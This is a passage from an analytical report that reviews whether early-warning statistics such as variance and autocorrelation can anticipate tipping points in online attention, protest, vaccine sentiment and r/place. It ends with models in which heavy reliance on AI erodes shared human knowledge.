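with an exponent α that depends on the type of transition. For a fold, variance is proportional to 1/√m, so if m falls to zero at a steady pace, α is −1/2. For a Hopf bifurcation and some others, the recovery rate is proportional to m itself, and α is −1. Between four weeks and one week before the event, variance would therefore double on the way to a fold and quadruple on the way to a Hopf bifurcation.

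The exponents for Halloween and Christmas were very close to −1, and Thanksgiving's was steeper. None of the three matched the exponent for a fold, the kind of transition that causes hysteresis in lakes. Measuring the exponent also requires knowing t_c, the time of the transition, which a forecaster would not know.

The hashtag #michaeljackson, by contrast, spiked without warning when the singer died unexpectedly, and the spikes in #flu looked random. #trick peaked at Halloween, like #halloween, but its variance and autocorrelation began to rise only very shortly before the peak. Kuehn and colleagues called their result a proof of principle and did not claim that it could predict unknown events. *Special events and the dynamical statistics of Twitter* (Oxford University Press, 2014), a short account of the same work, adds that variance and autocorrelation do not predict many of the spikes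 on Twitter.

### Why a calendar date looks like a tipping point

People talk more about Christmas as it approaches because they can see it coming. Sano, Yamada and colleagues (2011), in *Empirical analysis of collective human behavior for extraordinary events in blogosphere*, studied this kind of build-up in 1.8 billion Japanese blog entries, using the names of holidays and annual events as well as dates such as "May 9th". They described it with the equation

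dx/dt = a·x/(t_c − t) + noise

where x is the number of entries containing the word on a given day. The pressure to write grows as the remaining time shrinks, and it grows with the number of people already writing. Without the noise, the solution is x ∝ (t_c − t)^(−a), so with a = 1 the number of entries doubles whenever the remaining time halves. On average a was 1.40 for holidays and annual events and 0.79 for dates. The equation contains no resting state to which x returns after a shock, so there is no recovery that could slow down.

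Variance rises anyway, because larger counts fluctuate more. As *Statistics of collective human behaviors observed in blog entries* (2009) showed, rare words follow the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, while for common words the standard deviation is proportional to the mean. Sano and colleagues combined the two cases in one formula:

variance ≈ x + 0.0064x²

The daily count of a word that appears in 100 entries a day has a variance of 164. At 1,000 entries a day, the variance is 7,400, 45 times as high. Removing a linear trend does not correct for this increase, because the fluctuations around the trend have also grown.

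The formula also predicts how variance rises, as (t_c − t)^(−a) for a rare word and (t_c − t)^(−2a) for a common one. With the average values of a for dates and for holidays, the exponent can lie anywhere from about −0.8 to −2.8. The exponent near −1 for Halloween and the steeper one for Thanksgiving both fall within that range. This is only a rough comparison, since it applies daily counts from Japanese blogs to hourly shares of tweets. But Kuehn and colleagues suggested that the steeper exponent might come from noise whose strength changes as the event approaches, and counts of a word that is becoming popular have that kind of noise.

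Autocorrelation can rise for a similar reason. Suppose a hashtag's use rises to 50% above its average and falls to 50% below it each day, with Poisson noise in each hourly count. At an average of 2 uses an hour, noise hides most of the daily rhythm and the lag-1 autocorrelation is about 0.19. At 80 uses an hour, the rhythm dominates and the autocorrelation is about 0.88. Dividing by the total number of tweets, as Kuehn and colleagues did, removes the rhythm only if the people who use the hashtag tweet at the same times of day as Twitter users overall. People who tweet about Thanksgiving probably don't, because they are mostly American.

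Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) gives the same warning in general terms: high autocorrelation in tweets may look like a sign of tipping when a holiday is approaching. This confusion is likely to be common. In *Dynamical Classes of Collective Attention in Twitter*, Lehmann, Ramasco and colleagues (2011) sorted 115 hashtags by how their use was distributed around a single peak. Hashtags that built up before the peak mostly belonged to known events, such as Easter or the Masters golf tournament, while those that rose suddenly and then faded included one about a school shooting. Lehmann and colleagues concluded that outside causes drive most of a hashtag's popularity and that spreading from user to user plays a minor role.

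Some researchers read a gradual build-up in online activity as a sign that attention is growing from within the network. *The blogosphere as an excitable social medium* (2011) classifies events this way, yet one of its examples of strong growth beforehand is the word "inauguration" in the weeks before Barack Obama took office, on a date fixed by law. Anyone looking for early warnings in online activity would have to remove scheduled events first, which is easy for Christmas but harder for marches, court verdicts and product launches.

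Unlike a tipping point, which is worrying because it is hard to reverse, a holiday spike also ends on its own, and use of #halloween soon returns to its old level.

### High autocorrelation when little is happening

Rifà, Vicens and Cozzo (2026, first published 2025), in *Virality detection and control strategies in rumor models*, studied a system that does have a threshold. They simulated 1,000 people, each with about ten contacts, who are either ignorant of a rumour, spreading it, or no longer interested in it. Spreaders pass the rumour to ignorant contacts and lose interest when they meet people who already know it. After losing interest, they eventually forget the rumour and become ignorant of it again. The rumour persists if the spreading rate is above a critical value and dies out if it is below.

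Autocorrelation in the number of spreaders rose near the critical rate, as the theory predicts. But it was also high far below that rate, where the rumour could not take off, because so few people were passing it on that the number of spreaders hardly changed from one moment to the next. High autocorrelation may therefore just reflect low activity.

Rifà and colleagues also asked whether the statistics could distinguish a rumour that had become more contagious from one that outsiders had boosted by adding 50 spreaders, as a campaign with fake accounts might. Lag-1 autocorrelation could not reliably separate the two. Autocorrelation over many lags did better, because it oscillated when contagiousness had risen and decayed smoothly when outsiders had added spreaders.

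Rifà and colleagues applied this test to tweets about the discovery of the Higgs boson, which physicists announced on 4 July 2012. The oscillations became faster after the announcement, which is consistent with both a rise in contagiousness and the burst of media coverage. This evidence is hard to weigh because hourly tweet counts also oscillate as people sleep and wake. The method also detects a change only after it has happened. They call it nowcasting, meaning that it estimates a system's present state. In their simulations, the spreading rate jumped suddenly, so there was no gradual approach to detect.

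The formulas for variance and autocorrelation also assume that a disturbance shrinks at a constant rate k, but Sano and colleagues found that attention to a news event falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of days since the peak. Attention halves between day 1 and day 2, but from day 10 it takes another ten days to halve. The apparent recovery rate therefore falls steadily after every burst, even though the public's ability to recover has not changed.

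### Anger before surges of #BlackLivesMatter

The largest test so far is *Critical Slowing Down of Societal Anger predicts Peaks of Social Movement Activity*. It measured the anger expressed each day in about 60 million tweets with the hashtag #BlackLivesMatter from 2015 to 2020, then tested whether anger recovered more slowly before surges, meaning abrupt peaks in the number of tweets. Pew Research Center's *Ten years of #BlackLivesMatter on Twitter* (2023) counted fewer public tweets, just over 44 million, over a longer period. The difference may come from tweets that users had since deleted, or from the treatment of reposts.

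Autocorrelation in anger was higher before protest surges, as the theory predicts, but variance was lower. Average anger did not predict surges, whether the researchers averaged it over one day or thirty.

The supplementary tables cover the main analysis for 28 window lengths, from under three weeks to about nine months. The outcome is the number of days until the next surge, so a negative coefficient means that higher values go with a shorter wait. For every window length, the coefficient is negative for autocorrelation and positive for the standard deviation of anger. The text beside the tables describes both effects the wrong way round. In a version that used day-to-day changes in anger, the average wait for a surge was 29 days. The wait was about 3 days shorter when autocorrelation was one standard deviation higher than usual, and 2.7 days longer when the standard deviation of anger was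 higher by the same measure.

### Explaining half of the predicted pattern

If slower recovery were the only change, both statistics would have risen. If the recovery rate halved, the strength of the shocks would have to drop by more than 29% for variance to fall. That could happen if surges tend to follow periods with little news. This explanation is coherent, but it differs from a valley becoming shallower and resembles the rumour model's quiet regime.

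Changes in the number of tweets per day could also produce the pattern. If the anger score is an average over each day's tweets, it contains less random error on days with more tweets. A gradual rise in activity before a surge would then lower the score's variance and raise its autocorrelation, as a better sensor does in a climate record. Repeating the analysis with the same number of tweets from each day would test this explanation.

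The result also depends heavily on how the analysis handles windows and trends. The table below gives the direction of each effect, or "unclear" where the effect was not significant even by the study's own test.

| What the model predicts | Detrended? | Window | Autocorrelation before a surge | Variance before a surge | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days until next surge | Yes | About 140 days | Higher | Lower | Explains 22% of variation |
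| Days until next surge | No | 140 days | Higher | Unclear | Explains 6% |
| Days until next surge | No | 270 days | Unclear | Higher | Explains 7% |
| Surge or no surge | Yes | About 10 days | Lower | Unclear | AUC 0.585 |
| Surge or no surge | Yes | About 170 days | Higher | Lower | AUC 0.587 |

Without detrending, the effect of variance changed sign at long windows. For windows of roughly 190 to 240 days, both statistics rose before surges, which matches the textbook pattern. But Jäger and Füllsack showed that a trend left in the data can raise both statistics by itself, so the pattern is weaker evidence here than in any other version of the analysis.

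Detrending with a smooth curve uses the days after each point as well as those before it, so a surge can affect the values calculated for the days before it. The version based on day-to-day changes avoids this problem, but its model explained only 8.7% of the variation. Much of that probably came from a control variable, the number of days since the previous surge, because the model still explained 6.5% in the main analysis with the shortest window, where autocorrelation and standard deviation contributed very little.

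The yes-or-no test is closer to what a forecaster needs. Across all the windows, the AUC ranged from about 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 0.59. The top figure may be too high, since it is the best of 28 results and the supplement describes no test on separate data. The two best windows also gave conflicting results for autocorrelation. A researcher using only 10-day windows would have concluded that anger recovers faster before a surge.

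### A lenient comparison with chance

To check whether chance could explain their main result, the researchers shuffled the days of the anger series 100 times and repeated the whole analysis each time. For windows of 80 days or more, hardly any shuffled series gave an effect of autocorrelation as strong as the real series did. The effect of variance was weaker, with a p-value below 0.05 at only 4 of 27 window lengths.

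Shuffling the data shows that the ordinary significance tests overstate the evidence. With windows of 140 days, the autocorrelation coefficients in the shuffled data had a standard deviation of 0.15, several times the standard error from an ordinary regression that treats the nearly 2,000 days as independent. This is probably because the windows overlap, as in the tests that Gamot and colleagues examined. The coefficient in the real data was −0.42, which stands out much less against this spread than its tiny p-value in the main table suggests.

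But shuffling also destroys every connection between one day and the next, including weekly rhythms and month-long news stories. Real anger levels are connected from day to day whether or not they have anything to do with surges. In such a series, rolling-window autocorrelation drifts slowly. The number of days until the next surge also changes slowly, falling by one each day. Two slow series often line up by chance, and more easily than a slow series and a shuffled one, so the comparison is too lenient.

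A stricter test would shift the whole anger series by a random number of days, wrapping the end around to the beginning, while leaving the surges where they are. This preserves nearly all the persistence in the anger series but breaks its connection with the surges. If the real alignment still stood out among a thousand such shifts, the case for a warning signal would be much stronger.

Outside events make the result even harder to interpret. In *Event-Driven Analysis of Crowd Dynamics*, a study of 36 million tweets about Black Lives Matter, Peng, Budak and Romero point out that offline events drive most online activism. Anger on Twitter could not have predicted when a police officer would kill George Floyd in May 2020. But many police killings cause no surge, and anger on Twitter beforehand might conceivably indicate how strongly the public would react to one. A fair test would take a list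 of comparable killings and check whether autocorrelation had been higher before those that led to a surge than before the others.

### Attention and belief

Even if a later study passed that test, its method would forecast protest activity, which is only loosely connected with collective epistemics. The number of tweets shows how many people are paying attention to a subject and moved to write about it, but not whether what they write is true or how soon they stop repeating a claim after someone refutes it. The link to offline behaviour is also loose. For 221 days in 2015 on which the #BlackLivesMatter researchers could compare the two, the correlation between daily tweets and the estimated size of protests was 0.23.

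Some surges in attention improve public knowledge. Wu, Gallagher and colleagues describe in *Say their names* how attention returned to earlier Black victims of fatal police violence after Floyd's death. This brought facts back into public conversation, which is one way a society corrects its understanding of itself. A false rumour could produce a surge of the same size and shape, and the variance and autocorrelation of the counts would not distinguish the two.

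A decline in collective epistemics might make surges rarer. If people no longer trusted reports of wrongdoing, or no longer saw them, a scandal that once drew millions of posts might draw a few thousand. A researcher who tracked only the number of posts would see a calm period. To detect the decline, the researcher would need a record of errors and how long each lasted, which none of these studies collected.

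## r/place and vaccine sentiment: warnings from machine learning

The discussion site Reddit has run an event, r/place, whose data do record something like errors and how long each one lasted. Registered users shared a blank canvas. Each could recolour one pixel and then usually had to wait five minutes before changing another. Reddit set no goal beyond the hint, quoted in *Compression in cultural evolution*, that "Together you can create something more." Users organised to draw flags, logos and film posters, known as compositions, and to repair them when other groups painted over them. In 2022, 10.4 million participants made 160 million changes in three and a half days, and Reddit published the time, position and colour of every change.

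Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025), in *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, used these data to predict when a composition would suddenly lose its image. The 2022 canvas held about 10,900 compositions, all under the same rules and recorded in the same way, whereas Slater had two events to work with and O'Brien and colleagues found only four critical transitions in nine lakes. The canvas has enough transitions to fit a method on some and test it on others, and it includes many compositions that nobody overran, which can be used to check for false alarms.

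r/place also resembles collective epistemics more closely than a count of posts does, because researchers can measure how fast a community restores an image after other people alter it. But a pixel is neither true nor false, and Falmagne and colleagues had no sure way to tell an attack from a change that the community welcomed. Anyone measuring how fast a society corrects its errors would have similar trouble telling errors from unpopular claims that turn out to be right.

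### How the predictions worked

Falmagne and colleagues compared each composition with a reference image, in which each pixel had the colour it had held longest over the previous three hours. They counted a transition when the share of pixels that differed from the reference exceeded 35% and was also six times its average over those three hours, so the change had to be both large and sudden. The new image did not have to last, and some compositions later returned to their old one. The study therefore tests warnings of abrupt shifts, whether or not they involved hysteresis.

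Every five minutes, they calculated 19 measurements for each composition, including the number of changes, the number of active users, the share of altered pixels that defenders had just restored, and versions of variance and autocorrelation adapted to images. To include recent history, they took separate averages of each measurement over 9 or 12 stretches of the previous seven hours. With five simple properties, such as the composition's size and age, this gave 212 features, of which they kept the 175 most useful.

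They then trained gradient-boosted decision trees on these features. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether attacks exceeded a certain level ten minutes earlier. Boosting builds the trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The final model added the outputs of 160 trees, each up to eight questions deep, to predict the time until the next transition. Falmagne and colleagues did not expect to predict transitions far ahead, so they recorded the time as 12 hours whenever the next transition was more than 12 hours away or never came.

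The 2022 data contained 1.53 million five-minute steps. The researchers kept each composition whole, putting compositions that accounted for 80% of the steps in the training set and the rest in the test set. If they had split the steps at random, they might have trained the trees on a composition at 2:00 and tested them on nearly identical data from 2:05.

Falmagne and colleagues adjusted some of the model's settings using the test set, which may make the results look slightly better than they should. They drew a new random split of the data late in the work to limit this. They also trained a model on all the 2022 data and tested it on the 2023 event, which had 8.6 million participants, a larger canvas and more bots.

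### What the trees could and could not predict

The model flagged half of the steps that fell within 20 minutes of a transition, at a false-positive rate of 3.6%. Most alarms would still be false, because only 0.3% of all steps were that close to a transition. The AUC was 0.835 for transitions within 20 minutes and 0.698 for transitions within six hours. Performance was only slightly lower on the 2023 data, which is good evidence that the trees had learned patterns that weren't specific to one weekend, although both events were the same game on the same site.

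The standard signals did much worse. Falmagne and colleagues tested variance, autocorrelation and the return rate, using both the level of each and its trend over 50 minutes. Variance performed best of the three, but the trees clearly outperformed it at every range from 20 minutes to six hours. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the trees had seven hours of data on many variables, while 50 minutes provides only ten data points, well below the recommended minimum for a window. It shows that a single indicator measured over a short window leaves out most of the available information, but not how well variance would do with a longer record.

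The overall AUC also hides large differences between compositions. In the test set, 139 transitions had enough data for their own score, which measures how well the model distinguished the last 20 minutes before the transition from earlier steps in the same composition.

| Warning range | Transitions with an AUC above 0.8 | Transitions predicted no better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 41% | 27% |
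| 1 hour | 27% | 38% |

Some of these scores use as few as four steps before the transition, so some of the very good and very bad ones must be due to chance. The contrast with the overall result is still informative. A model can get a high overall AUC partly by identifying which compositions are vulnerable, for example because they are small or simple, without predicting when they will fall. A society has only one public discourse to watch, so it would need a model that predicts the timing.

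The model's long-range predictions were weak. It most often predicted a transition in about 3 hours 25 minutes for compositions that were six hours from one, and in 3 hours 42 minutes for compositions with none coming. At short range, the model may partly have been detecting attacks that had already begun, since it relied partly on heavy activity and on attackers outnumbering defenders. Twenty minutes is long enough for each defender to restore four or five pixels.

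Falmagne and colleagues added measurements of spatial patterns, such as whether changes clustered in one part of the image, to test whether better data would help, but performance did not improve. They suggest that some attacks are unpredictable because the people who launched them had no strategy. Performance fell considerably when they scored the alarms more as an operator would experience them, with a pause after each alarm before the next could sound.

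### Removing hindsight from the data

An early version of the model looked better than it should have because of how a transition is defined. The share of altered pixels must reach six times its recent average. A composition that has averaged 20% over the past three hours would need to reach 120%, which is impossible. The trees could therefore classify every heavily altered composition as safe and every calm one as closer to a transition, without using any information about how compositions fall.

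After noticing this, Falmagne and colleagues kept only the steps at which the recent average was below 5.8%, which is 35% divided by six. Below that level, any composition that reaches 35% also meets the other condition, so calmness no longer indicates whether a composition will meet it. The restriction removed a quarter of the data.

Falmagne and colleagues also guarded against a second kind of hindsight. Volunteers had outlined the compositions in an atlas compiled after the event. Sometimes a new composition replaced a patchwork of several older ones, and the atlas outlined that area only because of what later appeared there. Someone watching the canvas live would have had no reason to monitor it, so the researchers excluded these patchworks. When they put them back in as a test, performance rose substantially, because the trees could learn that a patchwork inside a neat border was about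 to disappear.

Both mistakes would be easy to make with online communities. A researcher might define a community's collapse by comparison with an unusually quiet period beforehand, or choose forums to study from a list of those that later became notorious. The method would then score well on past data but fail in use.

### Why recovery can speed up before a collapse

Falmagne and colleagues used SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from individual features, to see how the trees made their predictions. They identified 12 patterns that preceded transitions. Some are specific to the game; for example, simpler images are easier to overrun. Others concern the speed of recovery, and these seem to contradict each other. Close to a transition, the trees relied on signs of critical slowing down but also on a milder sign of critical speeding up, meaning faster recovery from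 disturbances. Defenders were unusually active about 30 to 60 minutes earlier.

A small model shows how both can happen. Let f be the share of altered pixels and n the number of defenders:

df/dt = −r·n·f/(f + c) + A(1 − f¹⁰)

dn/dt = R(f − f⁴) − L·n/(n + n₀)

Attackers alter pixels at a rate A, and each defender repairs them at a rate r, with less effort when the damage is below a small level c and hard to notice. Damage recruits new defenders at a rate R, but they give up once the image is nearly gone, and L is the rate at which defenders lose interest. Now alter a few extra pixels. Before n has time to change, and while f is small, the extra damage disappears at a rate of about

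k = r·n·c/(f + c)²

For a given level of damage, recovery is therefore faster when there are more defenders. If the community gradually loses its ability to recruit, the number of defenders, n, falls behind, recovery slows and variance rises, as the standard theory predicts. If attacks increase slowly, recruitment keeps up and the image survives. But if attacks increase suddenly, rate-induced tipping can occur, in which new defenders speed up recovery before the collapse but don't arrive fast enough to save the image.

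In this second case, variance falls if the researcher measures fluctuations around their recent average, but it can rise if the researcher measures deviations from the original image, because the damage is growing.

Part of the speeding up in the real data was an artefact. In the most recent measurements, it appeared strongly only when a transition was defined as a very large jump over the recent average, which favours cases with a calm period just before the attack. Falmagne and colleagues discounted that part, but the milder signal from 30 to 60 minutes earlier persisted when they varied the required jump.

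This matters for public discourse because a sudden flood of false claims might bring out more fact-checkers and volunteer editors. The average correction time could then fall shortly before there were too many errors for them to handle. A researcher who watched only for slower corrections would conclude that the system was becoming healthier.

### Measles and the vaccine debate

Vaccination is a more serious case of public belief with a plausible tipping point. *Heterogeneity and homophily in coupled behavior-disease dynamics* (He, 2025) explains that people tend to copy the vaccination choices of those around them and feel less urgency when a disease is rare. High uptake therefore removes one of the reasons for vaccinating. If support falls below the level needed for herd immunity (around 95% for measles), outbreaks can return. Official vaccination figures often appear only once a year,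 whereas people post about vaccines every day.

In *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior* (2017), Pananos, Bury and colleagues looked for the standard signals in tweets about the measles vaccine and Google searches about measles, for California and for the United States as a whole. Signs of slowing down increased for several years before the measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in December 2014. The signs reversed after the outbreak, and Pananos and colleagues concluded that it had moved the population away from the tipping point.

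Speeding up followed the danger in the measles data but preceded the loss of an image in r/place, so it had the opposite meaning here. The study also cannot show whether the warning was correct, because the tipping point, a collapse in vaccination, did not happen. The outbreak may have prevented it, or the population may never have been close. An outbreak can also start because an infected visitor happens to arrive in a crowded place, whatever the trend in public opinion. One famous outbreak is not enough to estimate how often similar signals appear in places where nothing follows.

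Later simulations cast doubt on the positive result. Pananos and colleagues had supported their findings with a model in which random shocks followed a bell curve, and in that model the signals detected falling vaccine uptake. *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment* used a different model, with a separate component for social media activity. Variance and autocorrelation in that component predicted the emergence of disease no better than chance, whatever kind of noise the model included. It is unknown which model is closer to real online debate, so simulations cannot settle how far to trust the signals in the tweets.

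### Learning from simulated tipping points

Real tipping points are rare, so another approach is to simulate them. Bury and colleagues developed this approach in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021). As *Deep Learning for Disease Outbreak Prediction* (2025) describes, they took a general system of two equations and repeatedly chose its parameters at random. This gave them simulated series leading up to fold, Hopf and transcritical bifurcations, plus series with no bifurcation. In a transcritical bifurcation, two steady states exchange stability, as when a disease that used to die out becomes able to persist.

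Researchers trained a neural network to classify time series by type. The network combined layers that detect short patterns with layers that carry information along the series. Very different systems follow nearly the same equations close to a threshold, so a network trained on random equations might detect an approaching transition in a system that was not in its training data.

The network outperformed the standard signals on data from other models and on real records. But its training data contained only one type of noise, and both it and the standard signals did poorly on simulations of spreading disease. EWSNet, a similar network that O'Brien and colleagues tested on lakes, also did not work well, so success on some systems evidently does not guarantee success on others.

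In *Forecasting infectious disease outbreak risks from vaccine sentiments on social media*, He and Bauch (2025) adapted the method to vaccine sentiment. They trained two types of neural network on a simulation that links disease spread to vaccination decisions. The underlying model in He's doctoral thesis separates social media users from everyone else and includes homophily, people's tendency to mix with others like themselves. In that model, homophily slowed the spread of support for vaccination and brought the population closer to its tipping point.

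He and Bauch also added Lévy noise to the simulation. This noise consists mostly of small shocks with an occasional huge one, as when a post about vaccines goes viral, and it makes variance a less reliable warning signal. In a window of 100 values with a variance of 1, replacing one value with a shock of size 20 raises the variance to about 5, as much as in the earlier worked example of a system approaching its threshold. The variance stays high until the shock leaves the window. A network trained on many such shocks could learn to ignore them.

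On simulated data, both networks had higher sensitivity and fewer false positives than variance and lag-1 autocorrelation. He and Bauch then applied the networks to Twitter data and describe the results as quantitatively clear and easier to interpret than those of the standard indicators. This is a weaker claim than saying they are accurate, because a network can produce a confident probability whether or not a tipping point is near. A clear result may also be easier to misread than a noisy one. AZoLifeSciences' *Social Media Can Warn of Declining Vaccine Support Before Outbreaks* (2025) lists possible overfitting to simulated patterns and the short length of the real series among the method's limitations.

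The simulated comparison does not settle much either, for the same reason that Boettiger and Hastings' perfect score on the ice core did not. Good results on similar simulations show only that the networks learned the model behind them. In the University of Waterloo's *Predicting disease outbreaks using social media*, Bauch says he hopes to give public health officials a tool for finding the populations at highest risk. Before officials rely on it, someone should run it on many towns or regions, including those where support for vaccines held steady, and count the false alarms.

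Researchers can also use simulations to identify possible new warning signals. In *Spatial early warning signals of social and epidemiological tipping points*, Phillips, Anand and Bauch (2020) simulated disease spreading through one network and opinions about vaccines spreading through another. They tested indicators of how closely simulated people's opinions matched those of their neighbours in the network. To use these indicators on real people, researchers would need to know who influences whom, which they can only partly infer from follows and replies.

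### Which method could work without past cases

The r/place study had many real transitions to train on, probably about a thousand if 0.3% of its 1.53 million steps fell within 20 minutes of one. Training on real cases allowed the trees to learn warning signs that nobody had built into the data. For example, compositions were more likely to fall when their own communities had stopped changing them. The equation for a fold has no term for this, so a network trained on simulations of that equation could not have learned it. Falmagne and colleagues make the same point about simulated training data in general.

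Researchers can simulate as many cases as they want and know for certain which ones tip. But the choice of model determines what the network will recognise. If every simulated collapse follows a period of slower recovery, the network may well treat faster recovery as a sign of safety, and it would then miss a collapse like the sudden attacks in r/place. Including rate-induced tipping in the simulations would help, but researchers know to do this only because they have already seen the problem in r/place.

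Researchers can combine the methods by training a network on simulations and then adjusting it with a few real cases. Falmagne and colleagues think this might find more signals than training on simulations alone, but signs that are absent from the simulations may be too faint to detect in a handful of real examples.

No society has yet gone through the kind of decline in collective epistemics that AI might cause, so a model cannot be trained on real examples of it. The nearest substitute would be smaller communities that have already failed, such as forums overrun by spam or wikis whose editors left. There are probably enough of these to train a model, but it is unclear whether it would work for a country, since the best evidence of transfer so far is from one round of r/place to the next.

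That leaves simulation as the only method that could address the decline directly. Researchers could measure a trained network's false-positive rate by running it on years of data from many communities that remained healthy, but they could not measure its sensitivity without real declines to detect. Confidence that the network would detect a decline early enough would therefore depend entirely on whether the simulation correctly represented how public discourse fails.

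## Models in which AI use makes shared knowledge collapse

A researcher has to decide whether public discourse has a threshold before simulating how it fails. If AI weakens shared knowledge gradually and reversibly, there is no tipping point to warn of. Measuring the decline regularly would then be more useful than tracking variance or autocorrelation.

Several models published in 2026 produce a threshold, at least under some conditions. The best known leads to "knowledge collapse", a lasting state in which people no longer replenish the shared stock of general knowledge. Peterson used the phrase for something milder, a "progressive narrowing over time" as people rely more on AI (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). Knowledge could narrow this way slowly and recover fully, so Peterson's definition does not imply a tipping point.

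### From private effort to public knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives the most developed argument for a threshold. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Good decisions require both. The paper assumes that context-specific knowledge is worthless by itself, because a doctor who doesn't understand the disease can do little with a list of symptoms.

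People acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug can fix their own system and also explain the solution on a public forum. The explanation mostly helps other people, so the programmer investigates mainly to fix their own system. If an AI assistant supplies the fix, the programmer has less reason to investigate, and the explanation may never reach the forum.

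Each person may make better decisions with AI in the short run. But as general knowledge declines, people find it less useful to understand their own situation, so they make even less effort. This feedback can create a threshold.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by its precision X, which is one divided by the variance of the community's best estimate of the truth. It changes from one period to the next according to

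1/X_next = 1/(X + λ·I·e) + Σ²

where e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much public knowledge a unit of effort yields. Σ² measures how far the truth moves between periods, for example because a new disease appears. Old knowledge therefore goes out of date, and X can never exceed 1/Σ².

If Σ² is 0.1, people must contribute 0.5 each period to keep the stock X at 2, but only 0.11 to keep it at 1. The stock therefore collapses only if effort falls faster than the required contribution as the stock shrinks.

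### How strongly effort must respond

Whether that happens depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. If ε is 4, a 10% drop in the reward cuts effort by about a third.

When the stock of knowledge X is small, the reward for effort is roughly proportional to √X, so effort is proportional to X^(ε/2), while the required upkeep is proportional to X². If a small stock halves, the upkeep falls to a quarter. Effort falls only to half if ε is 2, and knowledge recovers, but if ε is 6, effort falls to an eighth and knowledge keeps shrinking.

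The dividing line is therefore 4. Below it, every community that starts with some general knowledge ends up at the same positive level. More accurate AI lowers that level smoothly, and it would rise again if the AI became less accurate.

Above 4, a community can have two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. An unstable level between them acts as the hilltop. As AI advice becomes more accurate, the high state falls and the unstable level rises, until they meet at a critical accuracy and disappear in a fold. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge falls to zero from any starting level.

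The critical accuracy rises slowly with the number of people who pool their knowledge, I. In very large communities it is roughly (2/ε)·ln I, measured as a precision. At a precision of 1, the typical error in the AI's advice equals the largest error a decision can tolerate. If ε is 5, pooling knowledge among a thousand times as many people raises the critical precision by only about 2.8.

The fold also brings hysteresis, so once the stock has fallen below the hilltop, making AI slightly less accurate will not restore it. Acemoglu and colleagues propose suspending AI recommendations until the stock has recovered, then permanently capping their accuracy. Even a suspension fails if the stock has already fallen below where the hilltop would be without AI.

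Recovery would slow before this fold, so the usual early-warning signals should appear if random events disturb the stock of knowledge (Acemoglu and colleagues include no such events). But recovery also slows as the stock shrinks when ε is below 4, where there is no tipping point. For a stock with a steady state X near zero, the law of motion implies a recovery rate of about (2 − ε/2)·Σ²·X per period, so a stock one tenth the size recovers about one tenth as fast. Rising autocorrelation could therefore indicate that knowledge was declining, but not whether the loss would be hard to reverse.

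### An archive that people and AI write together

Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, model an online archive such as Wikipedia with five variables: its size K, its quality, the skill of its human users H, the skill of AI models trained on it, and the volume of questions people ask those models, Q. Size changes according to

dK/dt = α_H·H + α_A·Q·g − δ·K

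where α_H and α_A set how much people and AI contribute, g is the share of AI text that moderators admit, and δ is the rate at which material goes out of date. Poor AI text lowers the archive's quality, which weakens both the people and the models that learn from it. Less skilled people then ask AI more questions.

They simulated nine combinations of settings. When people contributed most of the text and learned mainly from the archive, the archive and human skill both grew. When AI contributed most of the text and people learned mainly from AI, quality, human skill and model skill all declined. In another run, stricter moderation appeared to prevent the decline, but the human contribution rate was also five times as high in that run, so it does not isolate the effect of moderation.

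Nettasinghe and Zhao's simulations do not establish their conclusion that heavy reliance on AI creates tipping points. All nine runs started from the same values but used different settings, which can lead to different outcomes even in a system without a threshold. Finding a tipping point would require changing one setting in small steps, looking for a jump, and then reversing the steps to see whether the archive returned by the same path.

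They also fitted the size equation to English Wikipedia, using data from the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after. The human coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the AI coefficient rose from almost zero to 0.96. However, the data do not show which pages AI wrote, and Nettasinghe and Zhao used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for questions to AI. The AI coefficient therefore mainly reflects how closely the number of new pages followed page views. They call the fit a proof of concept, not a causal test.

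### How recovery slows in a model of adaptive capacity

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, considers a different loss, in which information stays plentiful but people become worse at solving unfamiliar problems. Battu calls this ability adaptive capacity, z, and lets it range from 0 to 1:

dz/dt = η·s·z^γ·(1 − z) − ρ·(1 − s)·z

Here s is how much people explore, for example by diagnosing faults and testing alternatives. Exploration builds capacity at a rate η, and without it capacity decays at a rate ρ. In Battu's main example, η is 4, ρ is 1 and γ is 2, and AI use of intensity a reduces exploration to s = 0.85 − 0.6a. Because γ is above 1, people with little capacity left gain little from practice, perhaps because their mentors have gone.

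At low AI intensity, z has a stable high value and an unstable threshold below it. The two meet at an intensity of about 0.583. Above that intensity, capacity falls towards zero.

Battu does not calculate recovery rates, but the equation gives a rate of k = 4·s·z·(2z − 1) near the stable value. The table is this report's own calculation from that formula, assuming small shocks of constant strength and a measurement every half unit of time.

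| AI intensity | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable capacity | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Unstable threshold | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Recovery rate k | 2.94 | 1.86 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Time for a disturbance to halve | 0.24 | 0.37 | 1.04 | 7.1 |
| Variance, compared with no AI | 1 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 30 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

By an intensity of 0.5, the recovery rate has fallen by 77% and capacity by only 25%, so the recovery rate is the more sensitive measure. But anyone who regularly tested people on unfamiliar problems would probably notice a 25% decline without computing autocorrelation. Early-warning signals are most useful when researchers can observe fluctuations in capacity but can't reliably measure its level.

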